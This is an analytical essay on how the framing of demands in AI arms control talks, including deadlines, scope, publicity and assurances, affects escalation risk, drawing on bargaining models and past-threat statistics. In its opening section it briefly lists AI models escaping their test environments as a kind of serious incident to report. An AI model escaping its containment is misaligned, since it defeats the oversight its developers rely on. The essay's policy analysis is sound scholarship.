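# How the framing of demands in AI arms control negotiations affects the risk of escalation

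## What counts as a demand, an ultimatum and escalation

Arms control is diplomacy that limits the weapons states develop, build, deploy or use, to make war less likely or less destructive. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are among those who want to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI). An arms control agreement usually begins with a demand, which here means any request that another state change or stop something it does, with or without a threat. The framing of a demand is the way a state presents it, which may affect whether the other side bargains, hides its work or prepares to fight.

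A government might make a mild demand, such as asking a rival to report serious AI incidents to it, including drones that fire on the wrong target or models that escape from their test environments. A more extreme demand could be that the rival stop all large AI training within 60 days or face attack. The second example is hypothetical, and no great power has publicly made a demand like it.

| Feature of framing | Report serious incidents | Stop all large training in 60 days (invented) |
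| --- | --- | --- |
| Size: what the target gives up by complying | Some secrecy, some embarrassment | A leading industry, perhaps a military edge |
| Breadth: how much activity the demand covers | One kind of event | A whole class of work, civil and military |
| Deadline | None, or a starting date | 60 days |
| Delivery | Private, between two ministries | Public, or soon public |
| Reciprocity: whether limits bind both sides | Easy to offer | None on offer |
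| Assurance: what compliance buys | Hardly matters | Matters a great deal |
| What inspectors must see | A report, after the fact | Every large data centre |

Large demands are often broad, but a demand can be one without the other. An order to hand over one company's best model is very large but narrow, while a request that every AI developer in the country name a safety contact is broad but takes almost no effort to meet. A demand is sweeping if it covers a whole class of activity, as the 60-day demand does. It is maximal if it asks for everything the demanding state wants and offers no smaller settlement.

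George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994), rank demands by ambition: that the target stop short of its goal, undo what it has done, or change its government. For AI, the first two might be demands to halt further training and to delete existing models. They expect more ambitious demands to meet more resistance, but their seven American cases do not clearly fit this pattern, since demands to stop and demands to undo each succeeded once and failed at least once. The demanding state also has to decide how much to demand without knowing how much the target would accept. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares it to a poker player who sees only his own hand. Trager, in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studies what the target may learn from the size of a demand, which he calls its "scope", about the sender's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than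 accept a given settlement.

Reciprocity has two meanings that are easily confused, and a demand can be reciprocal in one sense but not the other. In arms control, the word normally means that the limits bind both sides. In *Coercive Diplomacy*, Crystal follows the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock in using it to mean the target's understanding that it will get the promised rewards only if it complies.

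Assurance is the promise that a state which complies will not suffer punishment or further pressure. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that every coercive threat needs such a promise. The threat "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a choice only if he believes that stopping will save him. Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that making a threat more credible makes it harder to believe the threat won't be carried out even after the target complies. For example, a state that moves bombers within range of a rival's data centres shows that it can strike, but also gives the rival a reason to think it will strike even if the rival complies.

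### Deterrence, compellence and the disputed status quo

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep a state from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence, a term coined by Schelling, is the use of a threat to make a state change what it is doing. Schelling distinguishes them by timing and initiative. A deterring state prepares its threat, for example by laying a minefield, and then waits, leaving the next move to the opponent. A compelling state has to move first, keep up the pressure until the opponent acts, and be able to stop once it does. It also has to be more specific about what it wants. "Stop where you are" is clear enough, but "go back" leaves open how far, and the target wants to know whether more demands will follow.

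Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collects four explanations from earlier work. First, the state making a compellent threat has to move first, which makes the threat less believable. Second, giving in to a compellent threat invites another, whereas a state that yields to a deterrent threat has only stayed put. Third, compliance is humiliating because others can see it. Fourth, people resist losing what they have more strongly than they pursue gains. If these explanations are right, it matters a good deal whether an AI demand is compellent or deterrent.

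Both definitions need an agreed status quo, and rivals often have none. Sechser's example is the American threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s. From Washington's point of view, they deterred an invasion, but Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein pointed out that Beijing could see them as compellent, an attempt to make it accept the division of its country. Sechser classifies threats by material facts instead. A threat is compellent if compliance requires a physical change in the status quo, and deterrent if the target can comply by doing nothing. This classification does not change how the target sees the threat, but Sechser defends it as a way to code cases consistently and says he is not judging who is in the right.

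Suppose a government tells a state that is already training large models not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. By Sechser's material test this is deterrence, because the forbidden system does not exist and the target can comply by continuing not to have one. Sechser leaves a close parallel out of his dataset, Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning that American forces should not cross into North Korea. Washington had already approved the advance, but no troops had crossed.

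The target would have good reason to disagree. Its companies have training runs in progress and data centres half built, each model is a step towards the next, and nobody can say in advance which run would produce a superintelligent system. To be sure of complying, it would have to stop some way short of that point, which means stopping something it does now. Schelling wrote that a threat meant to end an activity already under way has some of the character of compellence, because the threatening state has to say "by when" the activity must stop and may have to act first. Saying "how much" must stop is simple when the activity is discrete, as with spy flights, but harder when it is ill defined and hard to observe. Schelling's example of the harder case was subversion, which progress towards superintelligence resembles much more closely.

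A sender who wants the clarity of deterrence therefore has to set a limit that both sides can see, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in one training run. The threat is deterrent if the ceiling is above anything the target has already done and compellent if it is below that, whatever the sender calls it. Even a ceiling slightly above present practice may feel like a loss to a government that has already paid for next year's runs.

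### Ultimatums and the question of the deadline

An ultimatum, as George and Simons define it, is a specific demand with a time limit and a threat of what follows if the target refuses. According to Sechser, the historian Paul Gordon Lauren had already made the time limit part of the definition in 1972.

Scholars disagree about whether a time limit is essential, partly because they are defining different things. Schelling was writing about compellence in general when he argued that without a deadline "tomorrow never comes" and the threat is only a posture. Sechser replies that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open, and that whether deadlines help is an empirical question that a definition shouldn't settle. George and Simons loosen the requirement later in their book to a time limit "or sense of urgency", which lets them count the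 American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 as a tacit ultimatum, although it named no date. Sweijs, in *Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, requires both a deadline and a threat of violent punishment. It seems sensible to require a deadline for ultimatums but not for compellence. "Stop large training soon, or there will be consequences" would then be a compellent threat but not an ultimatum.

The length of the deadline also matters. Schelling observed that a deadline can be too short to meet or so long that compliance becomes unnecessary, and that a demand for lasting good behaviour needs some pledge or guarantee beyond the crisis. A demand to halt AI training raises both problems. A government could order its companies to switch off their training runs within a day, but proving that every run has stopped and will stay stopped would require access agreements and inspectors. Sixty days might well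 be too short for that, so a state could comply and still miss the deadline for proving it.

A state that issues an ultimatum is not always trying to get what it demands. Sechser notes that it may be bluffing, may plan to attack whatever the answer, or may make its terms so harsh that refusal will supply a pretext for war, as Austrian leaders hoped when they wrote to Serbia in July 1914. He keeps such cases in his data because the insincerity is often clear only afterwards. A state that received a very large demand about AI would be similarly unsure, at the time, whether the demand was sincere.

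### A scale of escalation

Escalation is a move to a more dangerous level of conflict. For a dispute over AI, five levels are enough:

1. **Broken-off talks.** The parties stop meeting, or suspend hotlines and inspections. Nobody is hurt, but each side knows less about the other.
2. **Concealment and racing.** The target moves its work out of sight, or speeds it up so as to finish before anyone can intervene.
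3. **Sabotage.** One side secretly damages the other's programme, by a cyberattack on a data centre, for example. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the prospect of sabotage by rivals would deter any state from an aggressive bid for AI dominance.
4. **Limited force.** An open strike on a few sites, or what George calls an exemplary use of force: just enough to show that more could follow.
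5. **War.**

A crisis need not move through these levels in order, and either side can take the next step. Concealment is especially hard to deal with because it can look like compliance from outside. George and Simons list four ways an ultimatum can go wrong, and they lead to different levels. The target may think the threat is a bluff, or may find acceptance too humiliating, and in both cases the demanding state must strike or back down. The target may believe the threat and start the war itself. Or it may accept in part, hoping to weaken the threat. For example, an AI power might publicly close one well-known data centre and continue the work elsewhere.

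### What AI arms control could limit

Fujimoto and Benz define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of dangerous military applications. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and AI in the command of nuclear forces both fit that definition directly. The use of AI in nuclear command is a current issue because the Pentagon's programme for linking its command systems, in which AI sorts incoming information for commanders, includes the integration of nuclear command and communications among its priorities. Arms control could also cover the supply of specialised chips and the large-scale training that uses them. Limits on training would reach well beyond the military, since the same general-purpose model can write office software and plan cyberattacks. States can also agree on confidence-building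 measures, such as incident reporting, which limit nothing and only make each side's conduct easier to understand.

Proposals for AI arms control usually focus on chips and computing power because these make verification easier, meaning that parties can check whether the others keep an agreement. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned, by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable instrument exists for AI, and nobody can examine a model and establish, to the satisfaction of experts on both sides, what harm it might do. Software is also easy to copy and hide. A large data centre is not, because it needs a lot of electricity and thousands of chips from a small number of factories. But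 counting a state's chips shows how much training it could do and reveals little about what it is training. Chip counts would also do little to control the targeting software in a drone, which can run on modest hardware.

### What the evidence can bear

There is no public case of one great power threatening another with force over a sweeping AI demand, so most of the evidence is by analogy. Bargaining models identify the exact conditions under which a large demand makes war more likely, provided that governments reason as the models assume. Statistics on past threats, chiefly Sechser's dataset of 210 episodes, give rates of success and failure, but only 20 of its 242 challenger-target pairs are between major powers. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single phrase or deadline, although most participants don't face the stakes a government would. The history of ultimatums shows how governments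 acted under real pressure, but historians can't test whether a milder note would have changed the outcome in July 1914.

Nuclear negotiations show that armed rivals can accept limits and inspectors, though nuclear weapons are much easier to count than software. Demands that weaker states disarm are the best guide to what happens to assurances after a state complies, though a great power would have more ways to refuse. Studies of verification can establish what inspectors could detect, but not whether a government would let them in. AI diplomacy, including the dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, is direct evidence of what states will ask of each other, but it covers only the modest demands they have made so far.

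## What bargaining models say about large demands

War is destructive, so it is puzzling that states sometimes fight when both would have done better to settle beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main explanations. First, a state does not know how much its rival would concede, and the rival has an incentive to exaggerate its resolve. Second, both sides can see a deal they prefer to war, but at least one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it. A state that makes a large demand without knowing its rival's limits therefore risks war, and the rival may refuse even a demand it could otherwise accept if it doubts that the deal will be kept.

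### A demand made without knowing the target's limit

Sechser works out the gamble in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, using a simple version of Fearon's model. A coercer, meaning a state that makes a demand under threat of force, wants a share of a prize that the target holds. The whole prize is worth 1. In an AI dispute the prize might be the target's freedom to train whatever models it likes, so that a demand of 1 would be a complete halt and a demand of 0.05 might be incident reports. The model has three steps:

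1. The coercer demands a share, x.
2. The target accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the coercer gets x and the target keeps 1 − x.
3. If the target refuses, the two sides fight and the winner takes the whole prize. The coercer wins with probability p, and each side pays a cost for fighting whether it wins or loses.

The coercer's payoff from war is therefore p minus its cost of fighting, and the target's is 1 − p minus its own cost. The target accepts any demand x up to p plus its cost, because that leaves it at least as well off as war would. A coercer that knew this limit would demand exactly that much, and the target would accept rather than fight. A stronger coercer would get more, but its demands would be no more likely to succeed. In this model, then, a large demand is dangerous when the coercer has to guess the limit, as Soviet negotiators did with Finland in 1939, but not when it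 knows the limit.

To model the guess, Sechser supposes that the target may be "tough", with a low cost of war, or "weak", with a high one. The coercer doesn't know which, but it puts the probability of a tough target at τ (the Greek letter tau). Take p = 0.5 and some invented costs: 0.1 for the coercer, 0.1 for a tough target and 0.3 for a weak one. A tough target expects 0.4 from war, so it accepts demands up to 0.6. A weak target expects only 0.2 and accepts demands up to 0.8. If τ is 0.4, the coercer's options look like this:

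| Demand | Tough target | Weak target | Chance of war | Coercer's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 (safe) | Accepts | Accepts | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | Fights | Accepts | 40% | 0.58 |
| 0.8 (risky) | Fights | Accepts | 40% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | Fights | Fights | 100% | 0.40 |

The risky demand is worth 0.64 to the coercer because it gives a 60% chance of getting 0.8 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.4. A rational coercer would therefore turn down a certain 0.60 and accept a 40% risk of war. If war comes, each side expects 0.4, so both would have preferred an even split.

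How sure must the coercer be that the target is weak before the gamble pays? Raising the demand from safe to risky gains it the difference between the two targets' costs if the target is weak. If the target is tough, it loses the coercer's own cost plus the tough target's cost. The two balance when τ equals a threshold that Sechser calls τ*:

τ* = (weak target's cost − tough target's cost) / (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)

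The cutoff here is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. The coercer makes the risky demand if it thinks the chance of a tough target is below this cutoff, and the safe demand otherwise.

The risk of war rises with τ until τ reaches the threshold, then drops to zero. A coercer that sees a 49% chance of a tough target runs a 49% risk of war, while one that sees a 51% chance asks for only 0.6 and gets it. Sechser concludes that coercion should succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve, because coercers ask them for less. Giving in therefore doesn't necessarily show weakness, since a tough state might also have accepted the demand.

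Moderating a demand reduces the risk of war only if the demand falls far enough. In the model, a demand of 0.7 is exactly as likely to cause a war as a demand of 0.8, and it gains less if accepted. This is partly because the model has only two types of target; with many types, each increase in the demand would add a little more risk. But something similar could easily happen in practice. A government that softened "stop all training" to "stop all large training" would see that as a real concession, and might still be asking for more than a tough rival would give up.

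Uncertainty about the target's resolve also makes the gamble more attractive. If the weak target's cost were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the risky demand would be 0.9 and the threshold would rise to 0.6. I expect this uncertainty to be unusually large for AI, because governments don't agree even among themselves about what advanced AI will be worth.

### The prospect of another demand

Coercers often make further demands, so Sechser adds a possible second dispute over a new prize. This prize is worth δ today, which accounts for delay and the chance that no second dispute arises. Suppose δ is 0.5. A weak target that accepts the first demand reveals its weakness, so the coercer will demand 0.8 next time and leave it 0.2, worth 0.1 today. A weak target that fights will seem tough, so the coercer will demand only 0.6 next time and leave it 0.4, worth 0.2 today.

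Looking tough is therefore worth an extra 0.1, so the weak target now refuses any demand above 0.7. At exactly 0.7 it is indifferent, because accepting gives it 0.3 now and 0.1 later, while fighting gives it 0.2 now and 0.2 later. A weak target would have accepted a one-off demand of 0.8, but that demand now leads to war with either type of target.

A coercer that understands this asks for 0.7 and still risks refusal by a tough target. In Sechser's model, the coercer understands this because both sides know how likely a second dispute is. Real governments may disagree about that likelihood. A coercer might sincerely regard a halt to large training runs as its final demand, while the target expects further demands for its chips and existing models. The coercer would then ask for 0.8, expecting a weak target to accept, but even a weak target would refuse.

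This gives a precise meaning to Schelling's point that threats need assurances. If the coercer could convince the target that no second demand would follow, δ would fall to zero and the weak target would accept 0.8 again. A tough target would still refuse anything above 0.6.

### Why greater power can mean more failures

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a coercer's power affects the risk of war through the costs of fighting, not through its chance of winning, p. The formula for τ* does not include p, because a better chance of winning raises the safe and risky demands by the same amount. But a stronger coercer also suffers less in a war and hurts the target more, so it loses less if the risky demand leads to war and gains more if the target is weak.

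For example, suppose the coercer's chance of winning rises to 0.6, its own cost falls to 0.04, and the target's costs rise by a fifth, to 0.12 if it is tough and 0.36 if it is weak. The safe demand is now 0.72 and the risky one is 0.96. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so a coercer that believes there is a 55% chance that the target is tough would have made the safe demand before but now makes the risky one.

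Sechser also calculates how often demands would fail across many crises, assuming that every value of τ is equally common. With a threshold of 0.5, the coercer gambles in half of the crises, and in those the target is tough a quarter of the time on average, so 12.5% of demands fail. For a stronger coercer with a threshold of 0.6, the figure is 18%. The stronger coercer fails more often because it can tolerate more risk, but it still does better overall.

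The result depends on the assumption that power changes the costs of war. That assumption seems doubtful between nuclear powers, because a conventional or technological advantage might do little to reduce the stronger side's costs in a nuclear war. If the coercer's costs hardly fall, much of the extra temptation disappears.

Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, keeps costs separate from power and still finds two opposing effects, with weaker states accepting more but stronger states demanding more. His two states start from an existing division of benefits and can exchange offers, and each knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's. In the model, war is least likely when the existing division is close to what the states would expect a war to produce. This contradicts both the view that an even balance of power keeps the peace and the view that a lopsided one does.

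On Powell's account, a demand in AI arms control talks would be most dangerous when the balance of power has shifted but the division of benefits has not. A state that gained a large military advantage from AI might want to revise arrangements it accepted when it was weaker. Whether the shift leaves the two sides more or less equal matters little to this argument.

### When a larger demand shows resolve

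In Sechser's model, the target already knows everything about the coercer, so it learns nothing from the size of a demand. Real targets are often unsure whether the coercer would fight at all. In a model from Fearon's 1995 article, talk can't resolve this doubt because a state that would never fight can claim to be as determined as one that would. Trager shows that the size of a demand can be informative under different assumptions.

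Trager opens with Austria's demand in 1859 that the Italian kingdom of Piedmont demobilise. Piedmont was encouraging insurrections in Austria's Italian provinces. Under an available compromise, Piedmont would disarm and Austria would pull its troops back from the border, but Austria insisted on disarmament without a withdrawal. The British ambassador, Lord Loftus, learned of this through private channels and concluded that there was "not the smallest hope" of Austria accepting the compromise. On Trager's reading, Loftus probably reasoned that Austria would not have given up a settlement that Piedmont was much more likely to accept unless Austria was willing to fight for the larger demand.

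Loftus was right about Austria. Austria sent Piedmont an ultimatum that April, Piedmont rejected it, and Austria lost the war that followed. But Piedmont's prime minister, Cavour, had French backing and wanted the war, and a target in that position may prefer to fight even if it believes the threat.

Trager's main model has three possible settlements: a small concession, a compromise and a full concession. The sender makes a demand, the target chooses what to offer, and the sender then decides whether to fight. Neither knows which settlements the other would accept. Two conditions have to hold for the demand to reveal anything:

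- **Both sides gain from avoiding war.** If a state that asked for a compromise ended up no better off than if it had fought, it would lose nothing by asking for everything.
- **Larger demands are less likely to succeed, even when the target believes the threat.** Otherwise every sender would make the largest demand.

In one example that Trager plots, a moderately resolved sender values war at 0.35, the compromise at about 0.54 and the full concession at about 0.77. The target will agree to the compromise with 60% probability and to the full concession with only 20%. Asking for the compromise is then worth about 0.46 to this sender and asking for everything about 0.43, so it asks for the compromise. Only a sender that would rather fight than accept the compromise asks for everything, so the target can conclude that a maximal demand is serious.

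A demand for everything reveals who is willing to fight only if the target is unlikely to give in completely. If the chance of a full concession were 30% instead of 20%, the demand would be worth about 0.48 to the moderately resolved sender. That sender would then make the same demand as the highly resolved one, and the target could not tell them apart by their demands.

Trager finds that signalling of this kind often lowers the chance of war compared with the same dispute when demands carry no information. Without that information, a highly resolved sender might be offered the compromise and go to war over it, whereas a credible demand gives the least resolved targets a chance to concede in time. Larger demands are still more dangerous than smaller ones. In the example, the target refuses the maximal demand 80% of the time, and war follows. It refuses the compromise only 40% of the time,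 and some senders then back down.

Moderate demands also have a drawback, because the target may reasonably suspect that the sender would settle for even less. When France asked foreign powers to open peace talks with Prussia in 1870 and listed concessions it would make, the British ambassador concluded that France would yield almost anything except territory. In Trager's model, states accept this drawback because a maximal demand might get them nothing.

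The disagreement with Sechser comes mostly from what each model assumes:

| Assumption | *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* | Trager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is uncertain | The coercer, about the target | Each side, about the other |
| What follows a refusal | War, automatically | War or peace, as the sender chooses |
| Who gains from avoiding war | Mostly the coercer | Both sides |
| Whether some deal always beats war for both | Yes | Not necessarily |

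The models conflict less than they appear to, because in both, larger demands are more likely to fail. Trager's signal works only if that is true, and it is also why large demands are risky for Sechser's coercer. Sechser explains why a state might take that risk, and Trager explains what its rival can learn when it does.

Different demands about AI would fit different bargaining models. A joint ceiling on training runs would require both governments to act, since each would have to admit the other's inspectors. Trager argues that both sides usually share the gains from such agreements. An order to halt or face attack is closer to Sechser's take-it-or-leave-it demand. It would also be a poor signal if the sender had no realistic compromise to turn down.

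### Ultimatums and longer bargaining

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, show why a state may not avoid the gamble by opening with a large demand and lowering it if the target refuses. A target that expects better terms after a refusal will refuse the first demand even if it could accept it. The coercer then learns nothing from the refusal and faces the same choice as before.

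Their more general result covers a wide class of negotiations in which only the target knows what war is worth to it. Any two types of target that settle must get the same terms, or the one with the worse terms would imitate the other. So in every negotiation in this class, the weaker types settle on one set of terms and the stronger types fight. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer could produce the same terms and the same risk of war.

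Some ways of negotiating can still be more dangerous than others. Fey and Kenkel give an example in which both sides state their demands at the same time and fight if the demands add up to more than the prize. Depending on what each side expects of the other, this procedure can carry a higher, equal, or lower risk of war than the coercer's best ultimatum. That ultimatum is best only for the side that issues it and, like the demand of 0.8 above, may involve a substantial chance of war.

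The result probably doesn't carry over well to AI. Fey and Kenkel assume that bargaining doesn't change the expected results of war, and their extension to drawn-out talks assumes that delay hurts both sides. But a state that receives a demand to stop training could use the talks to finish a training run or move chips out of reach, so it might gain from delay. The coercer would then have a reason to set a deadline, and their model leaves out that reason.

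They also check their theory against 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14%). Controlling for factors such as major-power involvement doesn't reveal a clear difference either, although they acknowledge that the data can't rule out a meaningful effect.

The finding is surprising if one thinks of ultimatums as reckless, as Lauren did, but it may reflect when governments choose to issue them. If they do so mainly when they expect the target to give in, ultimatums could look harmless in the record even if they would have been dangerous in the crises where governments avoided them. Fey and Kenkel similarly note that their theory doesn't imply that imposing an ultimatum on a crisis would leave the risk of war unchanged.

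### Public and private demands

The demands Trager describes require no sacrifice to make, and they can work in private. Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. A bluffer would hesitate to risk this, so a public threat is more believable, but it is also harder to retreat from.

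The earlier example shows how a domestic penalty for backing down can either help or hurt the coercer. Suppose the coercer publicly demands 0.7 from a target it knows is tough. Each side expects 0.4 from war, so both do at least as well by settling if the coercer gets between 0.4 and 0.6. If the coercer's leader would lose 0.15 at home by settling for less than 0.7, a settlement of 0.6 is still worth 0.45, and the leader accepts it. If the leader would lose 0.25, the same settlement is worth only 0.35, and the leader prefers to fight. In that case, the public demand has eliminated every deal that both sides would accept. Against a weak target, the same commitment would have helped the coercer hold out for 0.7.

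Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu study this use of public commitment as leverage, including in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009). In a 2005 article, they found that each leader has a reason to make a high public demand whatever the other does, but if both do so, both may end up worse off than if neither had. They argued that this gives negotiators a reason to meet in secret.

Shuhei Kurizaki makes a different case for secrecy in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). In his model, the target's leader also has a domestic audience that punishes public concessions. A private threat is less credible than a public one but less embarrassing to obey. Kurizaki finds that these two effects can offset each other, making a private threat as compelling as a fully credible public one, with less danger of locking either leader into a war.

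A private demand can spare the target's leader embarrassment only if compliance also stays secret. A government could privately agree to report serious incidents, and few people would need to know. It could hardly halt all large training in secret, because thousands of engineers and investors would notice and ask why. Making a sweeping AI demand privately might therefore make the first conversation easier without sparing the leader the embarrassment of complying.

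### Concessions that shift future power

So far we have assumed that how the two sides divide the prize doesn't affect who would win a future war. But some concessions do affect this. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also lost most of its border fortifications, and less than six months later Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands.

This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it once power has shifted. It can cause a war even when neither side is uncertain about the other. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. What they are dividing now is worth 1, what they will divide later is worth 3 in total, and a war now would settle who gets both. If the target fights now, it expects half of 4, minus 0.1, which is 1.9.

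Suppose the coercer demands a concession that would raise its chance of winning a later war to 80%. After complying, the target could expect only 0.5 from that war (a fifth of 3, minus 0.1), and the coercer could hold it to that amount in a later bargain. Even if the coercer let the target keep all of today's prize in exchange, the target would end up with only 1.5, so it does better to fight while the odds are even. Both sides would do better with an equal split of everything than with war, but the coercer would have no reason to keep a promise of one after the shift.

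If the concession raised the coercer's chance of winning only to 60%, the target could expect 1.1 later and as much as 2.1 in total, so a deal would be possible. This illustrates the main lesson of Powell's later article, *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. In an unpublished 1996 paper on concessions that change bargaining power, Fearon had found that states may hand over a great deal peacefully in small steps when one large transfer would lead to war.

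Giving up AI capability may be a concession of this kind. Advanced models could help a state find weaknesses in its rival's networks, plan military operations, and build better models. If only one side stopped, the gap might grow with each generation. Nobody knows how much a given lead would change the odds in a war, but the target's beliefs also matter. A government that expected the next generation of models to be decisive would see a one-sided halt much as the target above sees a shift to 80%.

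The coercer may have the same worry about the target. It might be demanding a halt because it expects the target to pull ahead and can't rely on the target's promise to use that lead gently. Fearon's 1995 article similarly treats preventive war as an attack by a declining state on a rising one that can't commit to restraint. In a dispute over AI, each side might have reason to fear the outcome the other wants, because compliance could shift power towards the coercer and refusal could shift it towards the target.

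The terms of a demand can affect how vulnerable the target would be after complying. A target that pauses training but keeps its chips and models can resume if the coercer breaks its word, while one that has deleted its models and dismantled its data centres can't do so quickly. If the two sides start roughly level, a limit on both would also shift power less than a limit on one. If one is well ahead, a mutual halt preserves its lead, and the state that is behind may see it as little different from a demand to stop alone.

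## What the statistics of past threats show

The bargaining models predict that larger demands are more likely to fail. The most useful record of real threats for testing this is Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which covers 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001. Targets complied in full in 87 of them, or 41.4%. Sechser recorded what kind of issue each demand concerned but not how much the target would have given up by complying, so his data can test the prediction only indirectly.

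### How Sechser counted threats

An episode qualifies if one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. The threat could be made in words or through military manoeuvres that coincided with the demand, and it didn't have to come from a head of state. In the Cuban missile crisis, the most explicit American threat came from the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, in a meeting with the Soviet ambassador. Sechser includes it because Moscow clearly believed that Kennedy spoke for the president.

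Sechser leaves out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorists. He also leaves out demands that a state only hinted at, since the target might not have understood them, and demands that an owner renounce something the threatening state has already seized. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed Aegean island and warning each other to drop their claims. Each could have complied by doing nothing, so he treats these warnings as deterrent.

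A single threat against one target counts as one episode, no matter how many demands it supports. Japan sent China a long list of demands in 1936, but this counts as one episode because Japan made only one threat of force. The disputes over German reparations after the First World War count as several episodes because Britain and France issued a new threat with each new set of demands.

Compliance is full if the target accepts the main substance of the demands, and partial if it accepts some but not all. Sechser records separately whether the challenger (the state that made the threat) later used force to get what it had demanded. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, so the American threat counts as a failure, even though the United States and its allies then drove it out.

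His success rates count only full compliance as success, which may make long lists of demands look less successful than short ones. Suppose a government demands that a rival report its training runs, admit inspectors and halt its largest projects, and the rival agrees to the first two. This could easily count as partial compliance, and so as a failure. If the government had asked only for reports and inspectors, the same outcome would have counted as a success.

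Sechser compares his 41.4% success rate for compellent threats with earlier studies of deterrent threats made on behalf of allies and other protected states. Paul Huth found that these deterrent threats worked about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found a rate of 50% among great powers. The gap fits the common view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser treats the comparison as tentative because leaders may make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

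### Why stronger challengers succeed less often

Sechser compares how often targets complied in full under different conditions:

| Condition | Success when it holds | Success when it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenger outspends the target on its military | 59 of 163 (36.2%) | 28 of 47 (59.6%) |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 6 of 33 (18.2%) | 81 of 177 (45.8%) |
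| Challenger makes a show of force | 81 of 162 (50.0%) | 6 of 48 (12.5%) |
| Challenger is a democracy | 26 of 65 (40.0%) | 61 of 145 (42.1%) |

Chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as the first three. The first two are surprising because one would expect a target to be more willing to give in to a stronger state.

One explanation is that strong states demand more. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser attributes this view to Michael Allen and Benjamin Fordham, among others. The view also fits his bargaining model, in which a stronger state risks making a larger demand because it loses less if the target refuses.

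The other explanation is that targets fear further demands, as in his model with a second dispute, and fear them more when the challenger is strong. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that a challenger could compensate the target for the damage to its reputation from giving in, by asking for less or by offering a side payment (a benefit outside the dispute). But he thinks strong states tend to underestimate the damage and offer too little.

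If strong states' threats fail only because they demand too much, a state that is well ahead in AI could succeed by asking for less. If they fail because targets fear further demands, a rival might refuse even to report incidents because it expects a demand for inspections to come next. The leading state would then have to offer something in return or find a way to limit what it could demand later.

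Telling the explanations apart would require comparing strong and weak states that made demands of similar size. Sechser's categories don't allow this because they sort demands by subject, not size. Territory was at issue in 123 episodes, policy in 99, the target's leadership in 23 and reparations in 15, with some episodes in more than one category. Policy includes both cutting a tariff and admitting international weapons inspectors. A demand for AI incident reports and a demand to halt all large training runs would both count as policy.

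Part of the gap may also come from selection effects, because leaders choose which threats to make. A weak state would probably threaten a stronger one only if it cared a great deal about the issue or had some reason to expect success. Weak states that decided against making a threat don't appear in the data, so those that do may have an unusually good record.

The low success rate of nuclear-armed challengers may also partly reflect the period in which they made their threats. Nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945, so the group without a nuclear advantage includes every earlier threat, including those that Germany and Japan made in the 1930s, when great powers were unusually successful. *On Death Ground* (Haun 2010), a doctoral thesis on great powers' disputes with weaker states, finds that great powers achieved their aims, by threat or by force, in all 17 compellent cases between the world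 wars but in only 12 of 27 during the Cold War.

### Equal success rates, unequal gains

The political scientist Phil Arena, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, uses an invented example to show why success rates are a poor guide to bargaining power. Two challengers, one strong and one weak, each dispute territory with a different target. If they went to war with their targets, the strong challenger would end up with 80% of the disputed territory and the weak one with 20%. Neither knows how much its target wants to avoid war. Each target is equally likely to find fighting as bad as losing another 10% of the territory or only another 1%.

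| | Strong challenger | Weak challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share it would win in a war | 80% | 20% |
| Largest demand that any target would accept | 81% | 21% |
| Largest demand that some targets would accept | 90% | 30% |
| Success rate of the larger demand | 50% | 50% |
| Average share it ends up with | 85% | 25% |

The last row averages what the challenger gets from a target that gives in and what it wins in a war, leaving aside its own costs of fighting. If both challengers make the larger demand, they succeed equally often, although one ends up with more than three times as much territory as the other. Even with 500 crises of each kind, the success rates would be equal, and a researcher who looked only at them would conclude that strength made no difference.

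Arena was responding to a dispute about whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. He argues that researchers should study who gets what. But he says nobody has a good measure of this, and he suspects the question can't be answered.

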